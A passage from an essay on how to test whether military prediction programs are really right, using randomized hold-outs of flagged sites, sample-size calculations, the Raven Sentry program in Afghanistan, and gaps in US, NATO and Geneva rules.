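Boeken and colleagues proved that without measurements of this kind, or further assumptions, nobody can work out the risk without the program from records made while it is in use. They suggest a practical way to get the measurements in medicine: a doctor could state an intended treatment, then see the prediction, then treat the patient. An army could do the same with its commanders with almost no extra work. But the method corrects only for actions that somebody recorded, and it assumes the recorded outcomes are true, so an army that counted dead farmers as fighters would get a precise answer based on false labels.

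### Leaving some flagged sites alone

A hold-out supplies the missing cases by deliberately leaving some flagged sites alone. Suppose the army in the 1,000-site example picks 50 of its 200 flagged sites at random, leaves them alone for a year and raids the other 150. If the program has no skill, about 10% of the sites left alone will turn hostile, or 5 of the 50. If flagged sites turn hostile at a rate of 40% whether or not the army raids them, about 20 will.

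Chance will change these counts, but rarely enough to make one rate look like the other. The army could decide beforehand to conclude that the rate is 10% if it finds 11 or fewer hostile sites, and 40% if it finds 12 or more. This table shows how often that rule would be wrong.

| Sites left alone | Expected hostile at 10% | Expected hostile at 40% | Conclude 10% if no more than | Wrong if the rate is 10% | Wrong if the rate is 40% |
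|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 2 hostile | 7% | 17% |
| 20 | 2 | 8 | 4 hostile | 4% | 5% |
| 50 | 5 | 20 | 11 hostile | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Fifty sites are therefore plenty for choosing between these two rates, but too few to measure the rate precisely. If 5 turn hostile, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3% to 22%. Fifty sites also cannot reliably distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 20%. Even the best cutoff would be wrong 12% of the time if the true rate were 10%, and 19% of the time if it were 20%.

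Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derived a formula for the number of cases needed to detect that predictions change outcomes. Each group needs about 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²) cases, where s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and d is the difference between them. For rates of 10% and 40%, that is 16 per group. At that size, an average result is only just statistically significant, so about half of such tests would miss the effect, and an army would want at least twice as many cases. For rates of 10% and 12%, the formula gives about 1,900 per group. An army with only 200 flagged sites would very likely miss an effect that small.

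One test assigns predictions at random before anyone builds a model. In war, that would mean raiding places that nobody suspects. A hold-out is milder because the army only leaves some flagged sites alone, but it must choose those sites at random. Sites that commanders happened to skip don't count, since the commanders probably had reasons for skipping them.

The army also has to look equally hard everywhere. In the earlier example of hidden weapons, 50 flagged sites left alone would contain about 20 caches, but without a thorough search the army would hear of only 5. The record would then look the same as if raids had caused the hostility. A thorough search of all 50 sites at the end of the year would find the other 15 caches and show that the low count came from less searching.

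Neighbouring villages may share families and grievances, so a raid on one can anger the next. If the 50 sites form five clusters of ten, and outcomes within each cluster are moderately correlated (0.2), they provide only about as much information as 18 independent sites. One solution is to draw lots for whole areas. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this design for hospitals, with only some carers receiving a model's predictions. An army could give flags to some battalions while the others kept acting on their usual intelligence.

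### When nobody may ignore a warning

A commander may object that no officer can knowingly leave a possible attack unanswered. If raids do deter, and 70% of flagged sites would turn hostile without them, about 35 of the 50 hold-out sites will turn hostile instead of 20. The people who die as a result may include soldiers who never agreed to the experiment.

Raiding every site is also an experiment, but it has no control group. If the program cannot predict hostility and raids provoke it, leaving 50 sites alone as a hold-out prevents about 15 of them from turning hostile. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument about medical risk scores in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. A hold-out limits the harm of going without the score to a few patients, while a score that nobody can properly update may harm everyone. Under their assumptions, the total harm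 grows more slowly than the population, so a population eight times as large suffers only about four times as much. Patients in their hold-out still receive ordinary care, and sites in a military hold-out can still have ordinary patrols.

The argument is weaker for war, because a mistake may harm people far from the site. A stopping rule can limit that harm. For example, the army could agree to end the hold-out once 12 of the 50 sites turn hostile. If the program is useless, this rule will almost never end the test by chance. If sites left out of the program actually turn hostile at a rate of 70% a year, the rule will end the test after about three months.

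If even that is too risky, the army can respond to every warning but vary the response. It could choose at random between raiding a village and sending someone to talk to its elders, with extra guards at the nearest base in both cases. This would not show how much hostility there would be if the army did nothing, but it would show whether raids produce more hostility than talks do. The army could also give every flagged site the same guards and choose at random which sites get extra searches. This would test whether extra searches make warnings look correct by finding more, without leaving any flagged site undefended.

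Varying the timing of raids is easier, since an army seldom has enough troops to raid every flagged site at once and could draw lots for the order. But if the threat develops slowly, too few sites will turn hostile during a short delay to test the prediction. If 10% of sites turned hostile each year, an average of only 0.3 out of 50 would do so in three weeks. At 40% a year, the average would be 1.5. A delay is most informative, but also most dangerous, when the warning predicts an attack within days.

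### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Raven Sentry, an American program that warned of insurgent attacks in Afghanistan from 2019 to 2021, shows the opposite problem. Thomas Spahr, an American colonel who had worked on the intelligence staff there, described it in the army journal *Parameters* in 2024. The program compared current conditions with records of past attacks, some from the Soviet occupation of the 1980s. It used open sources such as weather data, news reports, social media and commercial satellite images to estimate where and when an attack was likely, and analysts reviewed its warnings. By October 2020 it was reportedly about 70% accurate, roughly as good as human analysts but much faster.

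Suppose this means that attacks followed 70 of every 100 warnings. The other 30 may have been false alarms, or guards may have prevented some of the attacks. If guards stopped a quarter of the attacks that were coming, about 93 would have happened without them, so the program was right about 93% of the time, but each prevented attack was counted as a mistake. If the attackers chose another town instead, the program could be marked wrong twice, for a false alarm in the first town and a missed attack in the second. As with the spring 1973 alert in Israel, a quiet day after a warning could mean either deterrence or a false alarm. Captured plans or prisoners' accounts might help distinguish the two, and so might randomly varying the response to warnings.

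Successful prevention can also make the next version of a program ineffective. In a simulation by Boeken and colleagues, acting on warnings cut the rate of bad outcomes from about one half to about 3%. A model retrained on the resulting data underestimated the danger. Their correction showed in advance that using the retrained model would raise the rate by 47 percentage points, almost to its original level.

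In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2021), the economists Mueller and Rauh worked out when an uncertain forecast is worth acting on. They used more than four million newspaper articles and each country's history of violence to forecast the outbreak of armed conflict, month by month, in over 190 countries. Outbreaks are hard to forecast in countries with no violence in the past ten years, because the monthly risk there is only about 0.2%.

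In one illustration, a conflict costs $100 billion, a month of preventive action costs $1 billion, and the action stops an impending conflict one time in four. If the risk of conflict is r, acting saves an average of r × 0.25 × $100 billion, which exceeds the cost when r is above 4%. A simulated policymaker did best with a threshold of 4.7%. If prevention works only one time in twenty, the threshold rises to about 20%. A fairly weak forecast can therefore justify action if the action is cheap and often works.

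However, a false alarm in this model costs only the $1 billion, because the intervention never starts a conflict. Mueller and Rauh acknowledge that they assume neither the forecast nor the prospect of intervention affects the risks. If intervening in a peaceful country had a 1% chance of starting a conflict, the average cost of a false alarm would rise by another $1 billion, and the break-even risk would rise from 4% to 7.7%. A raid like the one in the village could raise the break-even risk so high that no forecast would justify acting.

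Even helpful interventions would distort the record. Under the original assumptions, a country with a 5% risk is worth helping. After years of help that stops one conflict in four, its recorded rate falls to 3.75%. A program retrained on that record would rate the country below the 4% threshold and recommend ending the help that had kept the rate down. *If You Only Have a Hammer*, a later paper by Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, models recurring risks and a choice between early and late action, but a policymaker would still need to know what happens without either kind of action.

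### What official rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing to show that weapon systems work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". Relevant staff must be able to audit the systems' data sources. Officials must set standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service and watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests.

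None of these duties requires anyone to estimate what would have happened without the action. The tests are meant to prevent failures that lead to "unintended engagements", but a self-fulfilling error can follow an attack that went as intended. The directive also covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to a program that only rates villages or a chatbot that helps write an intelligence report. The department's broader AI principles call for testing throughout a system's life, but they do not mention a comparison with cases where nobody acted.

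Much of the debate concerns human control. Annett and Giordano write that the directive mandates human involvement in all operational engagements, but it only requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June 2026 to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The provision could stop a machine from acting alone, but it would not expose a self-fulfilling error, because the person in authority would read the same misleading file.

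NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, also call for human responsibility and for testing throughout a system's life, but they do not include a hold-out or anything like it. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful and to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Both duties apply before an attack, so neither shows whether a program's record of success is real.

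Medical regulators have left a similar gap. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European guidance on AI in medicine relies mainly on monitoring how well a model predicts.
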